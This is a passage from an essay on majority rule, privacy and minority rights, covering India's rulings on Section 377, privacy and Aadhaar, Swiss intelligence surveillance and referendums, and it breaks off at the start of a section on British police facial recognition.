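The NAACP's members needed privacy so that employers and neighbours would not learn what they believed. Gay people in India also needed it as protection from the criminal law. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code made "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" punishable by up to life in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the section in 2013. Nine of its judges later decided in a different case that privacy was a fundamental right, and in 2018 the court ruled that the section could not apply to consensual sex between adults.

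British officials enacted Section 377 in 1860, when Indians had no elected legislature, and the Constitution of 1950 kept colonial laws in force until a legislature repealed them or a court found them unconstitutional. But a majority can also wrong people by keeping a law it never voted for, and elected parliaments never repealed Section 377 in almost seventy years. Most voters disapproved of homosexuality. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2014 whether society should accept it, 15 per cent of Indians said yes.

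### Koushal and the "miniscule fraction"

In 2009 the Delhi High Court ruled that Section 377 could not apply to consensual sex between adults in private. The Naz Foundation, a charity working on HIV, had brought the case. The national government chose not to appeal, but Suresh Kumar Koushal, an astrologer, and several religious groups did. On 11 December 2013 two judges of the Supreme Court of India restored the section in full.

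The Supreme Court judges held that Section 377 punished acts and did not target any group. They reasoned that people who have sex in the ordinary way and people who have sex against the order of nature were different classes, so the second could not complain of unequal treatment. The Naz Foundation said that police and others used the section for blackmail and torture. The judges answered that the section neither required nor condoned this, and that misuse was something for Parliament to consider. They accused the High Court of being too anxious to protect the "so-called rights of LGBT persons".

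According to the judges, the High Court had also overlooked that these people were "a miniscule fraction of the country's population" and that reported court orders showed fewer than 200 prosecutions in more than 150 years. That count was a poor measure even of prosecutions, because most criminal trials never appear in published law reports. India's crime bureau, which began counting Section 377 cases separately in 2014, recorded more than 1,000 that year, though many involved children or force. The group was also larger than the judges implied. A few pages earlier they had cited the health ministry's estimate of 2.5 million men who have sex with men, which was about 0.2 per cent of Indians but more than the population of Slovenia.

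The judges also faulted the Naz Foundation for giving no details of harassment. But a man who swore that a policeman had blackmailed him over sex with another man would have been confessing to a crime. The US Supreme Court had recognized a similar problem in 1958, when it let the NAACP speak for members who could not come forward without revealing their membership.

The Court ended its judgment by saying that Parliament was free to repeal Section 377. This left a group that the Court considered tiny to seek relief from a legislature that decides by majority vote. In December 2015 Shashi Tharoor, an opposition member, asked the lower house for leave to introduce a bill to legalise consensual gay sex, and the house refused by 71 votes to 24.

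Koushal did particular harm to people who had trusted the 2009 ruling. For more than four years they had been able to live openly without admitting to a crime. Like the Japanese Americans who answered the 1940 census, they could not take back what they had disclosed before the law changed.

### Nine judges on privacy

The privacy case began in 2012, when K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, a government scheme that gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The government replied that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy, citing old judgments, one of them by eight judges. Only a larger bench could overrule that one, so nine judges considered the question.

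On 24 August 2017 India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Constitution protects privacy, in a 547-page judgment (Tomlinson 2017, *Case Law, India*). It based the right mainly on Article 21, which protects every person's life and personal liberty. The state may limit privacy only through a law, for a legitimate aim, and by means proportionate to that aim.

The government had also argued that ordinary statutes already protected privacy adequately. Justice Rohinton Nariman answered that a simple parliamentary majority can repeal a statute at any time. The Hindu quotes his conclusion that a fundamental right exists "notwithstanding the shifting sands of majority governments". The American census law's promise of confidentiality was only a statutory right.

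Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine, made a point of criticising Koushal. According to the Human Dignity Trust's *Case Digest Johar v India 2018* (2019), he called it a "discordant note" in the Court's decisions on rights and described sexual orientation as an essential attribute of privacy. He left Section 377 for another bench to decide, but his reasoning made the section very hard to defend.

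He argued that a right belongs to each person, so the state violates it even if it wrongs only one. He added that the number of prosecutions did not measure the harm, because the threat of prosecution changes how people live even if the police never come. He also held that a right does not depend on popular acceptance, since the Constitution puts certain rights beyond the reach of ordinary politics to shield people from the disdain of majorities. Koushal had treated the group's small size as a reason to refuse protection, but he saw it as a reason to grant protection, because a small, disliked group is the least able to defend itself at elections.

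Numbers still matter later, when a court asks whether a limit on privacy is proportionate, because a measure that saves many lives justifies more intrusion than one that saves a few. Koushal might have been defensible if Section 377 had protected many people from harm. But where adults consented, the section gave the majority only the satisfaction of condemning them, which Mill had argued is not enough to justify compulsion.

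### Navtej Johar

The next challengers included well-known people who put their names to the case, such as the dancer Navtej Singh Johar, the journalist Sunil Mehra and the chef Ritu Dalmia. They could withstand public exposure better than most people. The government took no position on consensual acts between adults in private and left the question to the Court.

On 6 September 2018 five judges ruled, in four opinions, that Section 377 was unconstitutional so far as it punished consensual sex between adults. McGoldrick, in *Challenging the Constitutionality of Restrictions on Same Sex Sexual Relations*, describes the decision as the end of almost 25 years of litigation. Chief Justice Dipak Misra, joined by Justice A. M. Khanwilkar, contrasted social morality with what he called constitutional morality, meaning the values the Constitution commits the country to whether or not most people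 share them. Nariman added that a law made by a colonial government should not be presumed valid, since no Parliament bound by the Constitution had considered it. Chandrachud held that the section discriminated on grounds of sex because it enforced stereotypes about how men and women should behave. Justice Indu Malhotra wrote that history owed gay people and their families an apology.

Saldanha and Salve (2018), in *'Majoritarian views, popular morality cannot dictate constitutional rights'*, count 72 countries that still criminalized homosexuality. Parliament removed all of Section 377 in the new criminal code that took effect in July 2024, including the part the Court had kept for sex without consent. Indian law therefore no longer has a specific offence for the rape of an adult man.

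### Shelter until opinion changes

The nine judges had defended privacy as something owed to each person. In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, the American security expert Schneier defends it for its benefit to society, using gay rights as his example. He argues that moral opinion changes partly because some people live in ways the majority condemns and others find out that no harm follows. If the authorities could detect and punish every breach, nobody would live that way long enough to persuade anyone. Privacy gives members of a condemned minority time to find one another and organise. Schneier grants that public visibility eventually defeated the prejudice, but he thinks the movement could not have begun without privacy. He also warns that people who can see everything their neighbours do will demand more laws against what they see.

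The argument gives no way to distinguish a mistaken prejudice from a sound one, because privacy protects people who plan violence as well as lovers. It needs a principle about harm, which Schneier assumes when he speaks of practices that turn out to be inoffensive. With that principle, it is a strong reason against perfect enforcement of laws that punish harmless conduct, because a majority that can enforce its mistakes completely is much less likely to discover them.

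In February 2010, while the 2009 Delhi ruling was in force, men with a camera entered the home of Ramchandra Siras, a professor at Aligarh Muslim University, and filmed him with another man. The university suspended him. The Allahabad High Court halted the suspension on 1 April, and he was dead in his flat within a week. Siras suffered mostly social tyranny, which the ruling could not prevent.

Secrecy also makes it harder for gay people to lobby, and it lets their neighbours go on believing that they know nobody who is gay. Many poor Indians share a room with relatives and have little privacy to protect. Chandrachud addressed both problems in Navtej Johar by extending the right to privacy beyond the bedroom. He wrote that gay people must also be free to move through public places on their own terms.

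The Court acted before most Indians had come to accept homosexuality. Pew found that 37 per cent accepted it in 2019, the year after the judgment, up from 15 per cent five years earlier. The judgment and the long campaign against Section 377 may each have caused part of that rise, but two polls cannot separate their effects. Majority opinion no longer seems to be the obstacle to same-sex marriage. In 2023, 53 per cent told Pew that they favoured legalising it, but that October the Court decided that the Constitution contained no right to marry and left the matter to Parliament, which has not acted.

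### The same right against Aadhaar

The Court returned to Puttaswamy's original complaint on 26 September 2018, twenty days after Navtej Johar. By then more than a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar, and the government had made an Aadhaar number a condition of receiving subsidised food and many other benefits. Four of the five judges upheld the scheme.

The judges in the majority did set limits. The Quint reports that private companies could no longer insist on Aadhaar, and that the judges struck down a clause allowing disclosure of the data on national security grounds. People no longer had to link the number to bank accounts and mobile phones. But the state could still require it for welfare and income tax, its most important uses.

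Justice A. K. Sikri, writing for the majority, applied the test from the privacy ruling, and the scheme passed because of the facts he accepted. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the judges treated the surrender of fingerprints and iris scans as "minimal" and presumed that nobody could use the system to build profiles of people. IAPP concludes that they could hardly have upheld the scheme without those presumptions. The American justices in Korematsu had also accepted the government's account of the facts.

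The presumption about profiling had some basis, because the Aadhaar law bars the agency in charge from collecting a person's religion, caste, income or medical history, the kinds of entry that made the Dutch register dangerous. But the Aadhaar number can connect databases that do hold such facts, which makes it much easier to look a person up in all of them. The system can therefore be dangerous even if its own records are sparse.

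Fingerprint readers do not recognise everyone, and they fail more often with old people and manual labourers, whose skin is worn. The government put the failure rate at 0.232 per cent. Sikri reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar because of these failures would hurt the other 99.76 per cent, and he directed officials to accept other proof of identity when a reading failed. Among a billion people, 0.232 per cent is about 2.3 million, close to the official estimate of the number of gay and bisexual men, which the Court had thought negligible in 2013. The government's figure may also be far too low for some states. Its *Economic Survey* of 2016–17 cited failure rates of 49 per cent in Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan.

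Sikri did not simply repeat Koushal's mistake, because the people who would lose from an end to Aadhaar had claims of their own. The government said the scheme stopped middlemen from stealing their rations, and a hungry person's claim to food deserves at least as much weight as a taxpayer's claim to privacy. When rights conflict, a court may consider how many people stand on each side. But the court did not need to choose between the two groups if the state could deliver the food with a simpler identity card. A scheme that benefits the majority and places its burdens on a few needs to be checked for such alternatives, because nearly everyone who votes on it will have found that the machine works.

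Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole scheme. He held that no rate of failure is acceptable when a failure denies a person food. He also thought the scheme reduced people to their number. Global Voices (2018) quotes his view that identity is "necessarily a plural concept", so the state may not force the many ways people identify themselves into twelve digits. Bar and Bench's *Aadhaar* reports that he also criticised the government for extending the scheme in breach of the Court's interim orders.

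His other main objection was to how the law had passed. The government lacked a majority in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, so in 2016 it presented the Aadhaar bill as a money bill. This category is for taxes and public spending, and the upper house may only make recommendations on such bills. The Rajya Sabha recommended changes, which the lower house rejected. Chandrachud called this use of a money bill a fraud on the Constitution. In a passage printed in The Wire's *Why Justice Chandrachud Believes Aadhaar is Unconstitutional*, he said that it had deprived the upper house of its legitimate role. The majority of the judges accepted the label because the law mostly concerned subsidies. In 2019 another bench doubted their reasoning on this point and referred the question to a larger bench.

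In 2019 Parliament restored some of the uses of Aadhaar that the judges had barred, letting banks and telephone companies use it for customers who agreed.

### A data protection law with an exit for the state

The privacy ruling had urged the government to create a proper data protection system, and Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The Act requires companies to have consent or another listed ground for using personal data, to keep the data secure, and to erase it when they no longer need it. Rules issued in November 2025 postponed most of these duties for eighteen months.

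The state has much more freedom. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the Act, for reasons such as national security and public order. An expert committee's 2018 draft had allowed security agencies an exemption only where it was necessary and proportionate, the conditions the nine judges had set, but the Act leaves those words out. State bodies that are not exempt may still process data without fresh consent to provide benefits, including data they already hold in government databases that the central government has listed for the purpose. This lets them reuse a good deal of data collected for other purposes. A court could still apply the constitutional test to a particular exemption, but someone would first have to learn that an agency had used their data.

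### Who should overrule a majority

The Court's record between 2013 and 2018 gives some support to both sides of an old dispute over whether judges should protect minorities. The case for letting them do so goes back to a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on milk mixed with vegetable oil. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that courts should normally presume economic laws are valid. In the footnote, he suggested that judges might look harder at laws that violate a specific constitutional right, block the political channels through which people could repeal bad laws, or target racial, religious or national minorities. Prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", he wrote, may curtail the political processes that normally protect minorities. Chandrachud used the same phrase in 2017.

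The American scholar John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He compared judges to referees, who step in when a team gains an unfair advantage but do not decide which team should win. In his view, courts should leave questions of value to voters, but should overrule a majority to repair democracy when those in power shut others out of politics, or when prejudice denies a minority the concern that representatives show everyone else.

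Ely's theory supports the result in Navtej Johar, since the lower house had refused even to consider Tharoor's bill. It gives much less support to the reasoning in the privacy case, because Ely distrusted judges who found unwritten rights. Koushal reproduces an older Indian judgment that cites his attack on the American abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*. The footnote's phrase "discrete and insular" also describes gay people badly. Bruce Ackerman, another American scholar, pointed out in 1985 that a discrete and insular group can at least organise, because its members know one another and live close together. He thought anonymous and scattered groups were often weaker. Most gay Indians in 2013 were anonymous and scattered, and the secrecy that protected them partly explains why they had so little political power.

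Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, made the opposing case in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). People who take rights seriously still disagree about what rights require, and Waldron thinks each citizen is entitled to an equal say in settling the disagreement. Elections and legislatures come reasonably close to providing that, but a court gives the decision to a few unelected judges. Judges also decide by majority vote, as in the four-to-one Aadhaar ruling. Waldron doubts that judges reason better about rights, because they spend much of their time on precedent and the wording of texts, whereas legislators can address the moral question directly.

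Waldron's argument explicitly assumes a society with courts and a legislature in reasonably good order, the legislature being elected by universal suffrage. It also assumes that most people are committed to individual and minority rights and disagree about those rights in good faith. If a condition fails, he says, his case against judicial review no longer holds, though that does not always make judicial review right. He thinks a lost vote raises the danger of tyranny only when the people who lose are also the people whose rights are at stake.

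Some evidence supports Waldron's case against judicial review. Britain's Parliament legalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, while the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to punish it as late as 1986. The Indian judges of 2013 were no wiser than legislators. As Waldron says courts do, they sorted acts into classes and distinguished foreign precedents instead of asking whether it was wrong to imprison people for having sex. But the conditions his argument requires did not hold for Section 377. No elected legislature had enacted it, and when a member asked for a debate, the lower house refused. Aadhaar fits his argument better because Parliament had at least debated it, although passing it as a money bill limited the upper house's power. Switzerland applies something close to his principle, because its courts must follow federal statutes even when those conflict with the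 constitution.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the American political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) think it is a mistake to argue about limits on majorities in general, because these limits protect very different minorities. A bill of rights protects individuals, while an appointed senate may protect generals or the rich. They want a "robust but minimalist" set of limits that stops majorities from taking away fundamental rights or legislating their opponents out of existence. They reject devices that let a minority govern. In Thailand, for example, an unelected senate kept the party that won the 2023 election out of office.

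This distinction separates Navtej Johar from Calhoun's veto. Five judges stopped the state from punishing people for their own private lives, whereas Calhoun wanted to let slaveholders control the lives of others. The distinction also complicates Chandrachud's complaint about Aadhaar. Levitsky and Ziblatt count second chambers with staggered elections among the institutions that limit majorities. The Rajya Sabha is one such chamber, and state legislators choose most of its members. Someone who thinks these chambers are dispensable might not object to the Rajya Sabha losing its veto. But the government was evading a constitutional rule that still bound it, and a majority that can choose its own procedure can escape the other limits in the same way.

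### The transgender law of 2026

In April 2014, four months after Koushal, a different pair of Supreme Court judges ruled that transgender people have a right to decide their own gender identity. Parliament included a right to "self-perceived" identity in a 2019 law, then removed it in March 2026. According to International IDEA's *Parliament adopts amendment to Transgender Persons Rights Bill* (2026), the amendment requires medical certification and limits recognition to certain traditional communities, such as the hijra, and people with intersex variations. Trans men, trans women and non-binary people whose claim rests on their own sense of gender no longer qualify. The amendment took effect on 25 May.

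India's 2011 census recorded 487,803 people, about one in 2,500, under "other" when it asked about sex. Parliament passed the amendment to the transgender rights law by voice vote, according to JURIST's *India passes transgender rights amendment*, so there is no tally of who opposed it. A committee set up by the Supreme Court and headed by a former judge, Asha Menon, urged the government to withdraw the amendment because it was inconsistent with the 2014 ruling, according to Watermark Out News' *Amendments to India's transgender rights law criticized* (2026).

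This case is harder for judges than Section 377 because an elected Parliament passed the law recently, and because legal recognition gives access to benefits as well as freedom from interference. In October the Court asked the government to answer a petition which, according to *SC seeks Centre's response to plea* (Mohanty, 2026), argues that transgender rights law could weaken protections reserved for women. The government can therefore claim to be balancing one group's rights against another's, as it could with Aadhaar but not with Section 377. But certification makes a person's body a matter for officials, so the 2017 privacy ruling bears directly on it. Concern about women's protections might justify rules for particular benefits, but it does not explain why the state should withdraw recognition from trans men or from people who seek no benefits.

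In June the Supreme Court halted the High Court challenges and took up the dispute itself. In August the government argued against self-identification but told the judges that identity cards issued before the amendment would remain valid, according to Roy, in *Transgender identity cards issued before 2026 amendment to remain valid*. The Court was still hearing the challenges in early November. Until it rules, a trans woman who did not get a card before the amendment cannot gain legal recognition by self-identification, though earlier cardholders keep theirs.

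## Switzerland, 2016 to 2026: a surveillance law approved by referendum

Unlike Indian voters, who never had a direct say on Section 377 or Aadhaar, Swiss voters voted on the law that governs their intelligence service. On 25 September 2016, 65.5 per cent of those who took part approved it. Nine years later a Swiss court ruled that one power in the law, the interception of cross-border communications, violated fundamental rights. This is an unusual test of Tocqueville's fear because the majority voted on the law itself, and the power it granted applied to the majority's own messages as well as everyone else's.

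### How the law came to a vote

Parliament passed the Intelligence Service Act in September 2015. It allowed the Federal Intelligence Service to tap suspects' phones, bug private rooms, hack computers and search cross-border internet traffic. A Swiss statute takes effect without a popular vote unless opponents collect 50,000 signatures, about 1 per cent of the electorate, within 100 days of its publication. If they succeed, a simple majority of the votes cast decides, whatever the turnout. Constitutional changes always go to a popular vote, and they need a majority in most of the cantons, Switzerland's member states, as well as a majority of all votes. Citizens can propose a constitutional change through a popular initiative, which requires 100,000 signatures in eighteen months.

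Left-wing parties and civil-society groups forced the vote on the Act. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Act on the Intelligence Service (Intelligence Service Act, ISA)*, they mainly objected that the service could monitor, record and analyse ordinary citizens' private communications. The government replied that strict authorisation procedures, stronger supervision and a right to appeal would protect people's freedom.

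The critics could point to a precedent. In 1989 parliamentary investigators found that the federal police had kept about 900,000 index cards on people and organisations, many of them foreign or left-wing, in a country of fewer than seven million inhabitants. Even after this scandal, about three-quarters of voters rejected a 1998 initiative to abolish political policing.

Recent terrorist attacks also helped the government. Islamist attackers had killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, 32 in Brussels the following March and 86 in Nice in July. Tamara Funiciello, president of the Young Socialists, said after the vote that the attacks had made it hard to convince people that more surveillance does not necessarily bring more security. According to Swissinfo's *Secret service agents have licence to hack computers*, supporters stressed that the defence minister, the cabinet and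 the Federal Administrative Court would all have to approve proceedings against a suspect. The government expected about ten cases a year.

That figure covered operations against particular suspects, not cable interception, which searches the traffic of people nobody suspects. A voter who relied on the figure could reasonably have thought the law would never affect them.

Swissinfo put turnout at 42.6 per cent, so about 28 per cent of the electorate voted yes and 15 per cent voted no. The low turnout is a weak objection to the result, because the people who stayed at home could have voted, but foreign nationals, about a quarter of the population, had no vote. Voters could also only accept or reject the whole Act, so the result does not show how many of those who wanted the service to tap terrorists' phones also wanted it to search everyone's internet traffic.

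### How cable interception works

The Act lets the service use cable interception to learn about events abroad that matter to Swiss security. An operation has five steps:

1. The service describes the information it wants and proposes categories of search terms.
2. A judge of the Federal Administrative Court decides whether to approve the operation. If the judge agrees, the defence minister must also approve it, after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. The first order lasts up to six months, and extensions last up to three months each.
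3. Telecommunications companies deliver the cross-border signals to an electronic operations centre run by the army.
4. Computers at the centre compare the signals with the search terms, or selectors. A selector might be a foreign phone number, an email address or a technical expression.
5. The centre passes matching data to the intelligence service, which analyses them.

The computers must search everybody's traffic to find the few messages that match. Heise's *Fundamental Rights* notes that the service admitted to searching without suspicion, and that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has classed the practice as mass surveillance.

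The Act forbids using a message if both the sender and the recipient are in Switzerland. But such messages often leave the country on the way. Two people in Bern may use an email service whose servers are in Ireland, so their messages travel to Ireland and back. A filter that compares the addresses at the two ends of each connection will find one Swiss address and one foreign address, and will treat the message as cross-border. Network companies also choose routes by cost and capacity, and may route traffic between two customers in Switzerland through Frankfurt. The centre must destroy domestic messages once it recognises them, but by then it has already captured them. Encryption hides the content of much of this traffic, though usually not which computers are communicating or when.

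The Act also forbids the service to use details of Swiss people or companies as search terms. Foreigners have no such protection, even if they live in Switzerland. The centre must, however, anonymise information about anyone in the country before passing it on, unless it points to a concrete threat there. The majority therefore accepted a search of its own traffic but barred the service from searching for its members by name, a protection it did not extend to residents who had no vote.

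A shortage of staff limited the legislatures Tocqueville described, but it does not prevent this kind of surveillance. The Swiss service had 281 employees in 2015, before the Act took effect. Automated searching, with the army's help, lets an agency of that size go through the communications of a country of more than eight million people.

### What the court found

Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital-rights association, and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the service to stop intercepting their communications. Because the service works in secret, they could not show that it had read any of their messages. India's Supreme Court had counted a similar lack of evidence against the Naz Foundation in 2013. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in December 2020 that the risk of the service processing their data was enough to let them sue, and told the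 Federal Administrative Court to examine the whole system.

That court gave its judgment (A-6444/2020) on 19 November 2025. It applied the standards that the European Court of Human Rights had set in Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom in 2021. Those standards allow a state to intercept communications in bulk, but only with safeguards at every stage, including independent approval beforehand, continuous supervision, and an effective way to challenge the surveillance afterwards.

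The Swiss system met part of this standard. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), people could sufficiently foresee the circumstances in which the state might intercept their communications, and an independent court had to authorise interception in advance. The Federal Administrative Court itself gives these authorisations, so on the second point the judges were in effect assessing their own court's work.

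They found four failings. The law did not ensure that the service processed only relevant and accurate data. It did not protect journalists' sources or other confidential communications, such as those between lawyers and clients. Supervision of the service's information gathering was not effective enough, and people affected had no adequate remedy afterwards.

Prior approval cannot make up for these gaps. A judge who approves a category of search terms does not know which messages it will catch. Only a supervisor with access to the results, or a court hearing a complaint, can discover that a search term meant for arms dealers has mostly caught reporters who write about the arms trade. In 2016 the government presented authorisation, supervision and a right of appeal to voters as protections. The court accepted the authorisation process for cable interception but found supervision and the right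 of appeal inadequate.

The failings also show that a power over everyone burdens some people more than others. Most people lose little when a computer scans their messages about holiday plans, but journalists depend on sources who may never write if they doubt that their messages will stay private. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1958, when it found that disclosing the names of the NAACP's members would discourage people from joining.

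The Federal Administrative Court concluded that the interception should stop, but it gave Parliament five years to correct the law because a revision was already under way and the service relied on interception for important intelligence. If the law still falls short after that, interception must end. Although the complainants had won, the service could keep processing their communications under rules the court had found unlawful. The delay has a practical justification, but five years is a long time to tolerate an established violation.

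The complainants may also doubt that any repair will be enough. Viktor Györffy, a lawyer who worked on the case, told WOZ's *Überwachung* (2026) that cable interception cannot be made lawful, because the technology cannot avoid collecting confidential messages. AG NDG (2026), a working group of civil-liberties organisations, wants Parliament to abolish it. In Big Brother Watch, the European judges instead required independent permission before analysts use selectors linked to journalists or keep journalistic material collected by accident. Switzerland could meet that requirement without changing what it collects from the cables. Györffy's argument is strongest if the collection itself is wrong, as it would be if officials photocopied every letter and promised to read only a few. Germany has followed the European approach. Heise reports that its constitutional court struck down the rules on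 similar interception by the foreign intelligence service, after which its parliament kept the practice but reformed the conditions.

### Why a Swiss court could rule against the Act

Article 190 of the Swiss constitution binds courts to federal statutes. A judge may point out that a statute conflicts with the constitution but may not refuse to apply it for that reason. The same article also requires courts to apply international law, which made the 2025 judgment possible. Switzerland ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, and since a 1999 ruling the Federal Supreme Court has generally held that international human rights guarantees prevail over conflicting federal statutes. The Convention protects private life and correspondence in much the same terms as the constitution, so the judges in the 2025 case found a breach of both but could rely on the Convention to act on it.

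Swiss voters had also chosen to keep the Convention binding on their courts, which weakens the objection that judges used a treaty to undo what the people had decided. In November 2018 they voted on an initiative from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, promoted under the slogan "Swiss law instead of foreign judges". It would have required courts to follow only those treaties whose approval had been open to a referendum, which the Convention's had not. About 66 per cent voted no. They had chosen to let international law limit Swiss majorities, though few of them can have been thinking of cable interception.

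The judgment also leaves elected politicians more control than many rulings on rights do, because it does not cancel the Act and lets Parliament design the new safeguards. Opponents of whatever Parliament passes can again demand a referendum. The general arguments for and against judicial review apply as they did in India, but the objection that a few judges have taken the final decision from the voters is weaker here.

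### Wider powers before the repairs

The judgment was open to appeal, but the intelligence service accepted it in January 2026, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025), which the trade magazine has since updated. The same month, the government sent Parliament a bill to extend the service's powers. It had divided its reform into parts. The first covers surveillance methods, data storage and supervision, and the second mainly covers cyber threats, according to save.ch's *Revision of the Intelligence Service Act*, which adds that the changes required by the court were to follow separately. In June the government decided to combine the court's changes with the second part, and planned to begin public consultation in October 2026.

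The National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, approved the first part on 3 June by 111 votes to 40, with 21 abstentions. Bluewin's *Intelligence service law clears first hurdle* (2026) reports that the Greens and Social Democrats cast the votes against and that most abstentions came from Social Democrats. The current Act lets the service use its most intrusive methods, such as phone tapping and secret searches, only against terrorism, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would add violent extremism. World Radio Switzerland's *National Council backs sweeping powers for intelligence service* lists further powers to monitor foreign influence operations, collect data from financial intermediaries, put trackers on vehicles and use AI to build personality profiles of people thought to be dangerous.

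Opponents tried to change the bill. The Swiss Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst (Nachrichtendienstgesetz, NDG)* (2026), the official comparison of the versions, includes a proposal to send it back with instructions to protect lawful political activity from surveillance and guarantee people access to the data held on them. A minority also proposed removing cable interception from the Act. The chamber rejected all these proposals. It also kept the AI profiles, although the Green politician Gerhard Andrey warned of a move from investigation to algorithmic prediction, as Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will dem Nachrichtendienst KI-Profiling erlauben* (2022) reported in an update that June.

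The defence minister, Martin Pfister, assured the chamber that the bill did not permit general surveillance of the population. That may be true of most of the new methods, but it is not reassuring for the people they target. According to WOZ, the head of the service, Serge Bavaud, made clear that a call to a demonstration could justify surveillance if officials suspected that violence might follow. The newspaper also notes that an official inquiry found the service's cyber specialists had obtained data unlawfully from 2015 to 2020. The bill would also lengthen the periods for which the service may intercept cable traffic, although the safeguards the court required do not exist yet and the legislature has five years to add them.

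The Council of States, which represents the cantons, approved the extra powers with reservations on 16 September (Diemer, 2026, *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*). Its committee had wanted to go further than the National Council and make it easier to ban organisations. On 24 September, Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate moves to weaken journalistic source protection* (2026) reported a motion in the same chamber to relax the protection of journalists' sources. The court had criticised the interception rules because they did not protect sources.

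Both chambers must agree on one text before the bill can become law, and opponents can then collect signatures for a referendum. The Greens were already considering one in April, according to the news page of the Swiss retailer Galaxus.

### Powers over everyone and powers over others

Swiss voters approve some measures that limit privacy or freedom and reject others. They do not always follow the government's advice, as six votes since 2009 show.

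| Date | Measure | Voted yes | Government's advice | People mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2009 | Ban on building minarets | 57.5% | No | Muslims |
| 25 September 2016 | Intelligence Service Act | 65.5% | Yes | Suspects and, through cable interception, everyone |
| 25 November 2018 | Secret surveillance of insurance claimants | 64.7% | Yes | People claiming benefits |
| 7 March 2021 | Ban on covering the face in public | 51.2% | No | Women who wear full-face veils |
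| 7 March 2021 | Electronic identity issued by private companies | 35.6% | Yes | Everyone |
| 28 September 2025 | Electronic identity issued by the state | 50.4% | Yes | Everyone |

Voters went against the government three times. Twice they imposed a restriction on Muslims, and once they rejected an electronic identity system that everyone might have had to use. The votes on face coverings and electronic identity took place on the same day. Researchers at the University of Lucerne had estimated that only a few dozen women in Switzerland wore a full-face veil.

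This pattern suggests that voters are much more careful with a power they expect to face themselves than with one they expect others to face. The vote on insurance claimants supports this, although any voter could have an accident and claim benefits. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that a Swiss insurer's secret surveillance of an accident victim had no clear legal basis, so Parliament wrote one. Supporters of the law talked about fraud, and people do not expect to be suspected of fraud themselves. The Intelligence Service Act benefited from the same assumption, since it affected everyone's communications but the campaign had been about terrorists. Voters therefore seem to judge a power by whom they imagine it being used against, and those people may differ a good deal from the people it reaches.

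In the votes on electronic identity, voters did see themselves as the people affected. Opponents in 2021 objected mainly to private companies issuing an official identity and handling the data. The government then designed a voluntary, state-issued version that would keep the data on the holder's phone, and it passed by less than one percentage point. The majority's concern for its own privacy led to a better law without any court's help. But six votes that differ in subject, campaign and year are weak evidence for a general rule, and some voters may simply have distrusted companies more than the state.

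Self-interest gave Muslims no such protection. In 2009 Switzerland had four minarets. The 2000 census had found that only about 12 per cent of the country's Muslims were citizens, so most could not vote nationally, and those who could were a small, persistent minority. The dispute began when officials in the town of Wangen bei Olten refused permission for a minaret and the canton overruled them. Opponents then took the question to a national vote. The canton had given Muslims the kind of refuge from a local majority that Tocqueville hoped for, but the national vote ended it.

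The initiative had been used this way before. In 1891, Swiss citizens gained the right to propose specific constitutional amendments. The first proposal to succeed, in 1893, banned the slaughter of animals without stunning them first. This outlawed kosher slaughter, and much of the campaign for the ban was antisemitic. The government had advised against that proposal too. A referendum on a statute can only block a law Parliament has passed, so it checks elected politicians, much as Tocqueville wanted, whereas an initiative lets a majority overrule politicians who are trying to protect a minority.

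But referendums have sometimes helped minorities. Opponents of gay rights forced votes on a law against homophobic discrimination in 2020 and on same-sex marriage in 2021, and lost both, with 63 and 64 per cent voting for the laws. Swiss voters approved these protections themselves, whereas in India judges had to protect gay people from a hostile public. Swiss voters may have treated gay people better than Muslims partly because gay people can vote and belong to families in every part of Swiss society, though opinion about homosexuality had also changed greatly by then.

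The best evidence on how direct votes affect minorities comes from decisions about citizenship. Some Swiss municipalities used to let residents vote by secret ballot on each foreigner's application for citizenship. In March 2000 voters in Emmen, near Lucerne, accepted the Italian applicants and refused almost everyone else, many of whom came from the former Yugoslavia. In 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled such ballots unconstitutional because rejected applicants are entitled to reasons, which a secret ballot doesn't provide. Many municipalities then moved the decision to elected councils or committees.

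Two political scientists, Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner, used this change to compare some 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. They found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent once politicians decided instead of voters. The politicians answered to the same residents, so a difference in local opinion is an unlikely explanation. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the main reason is that politicians must justify a refusal and know that a court may overturn it, whereas voters can reject someone because of his origin without explaining why. In June 2008, about 64 per cent of voters rejected a Swiss People's Party initiative to restore the ballots.

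## Britain: police facial recognition and who bears its errors

Unlike the Swiss surveillance law, which voters approved and which reached their own messages, British police facial recognition has never been put to a public vote. Parliament has passed no law specifically about it either, but governments of both main parties have funded it and most people tell pollsters they support it. The software that police forces use to search their national database wrongly matches Black and Asian people to strangers far more often than it does white people. A policy like this, which benefits the majority while its harms fall mainly on a minority, imposes an unequal burden.

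### How a face search works

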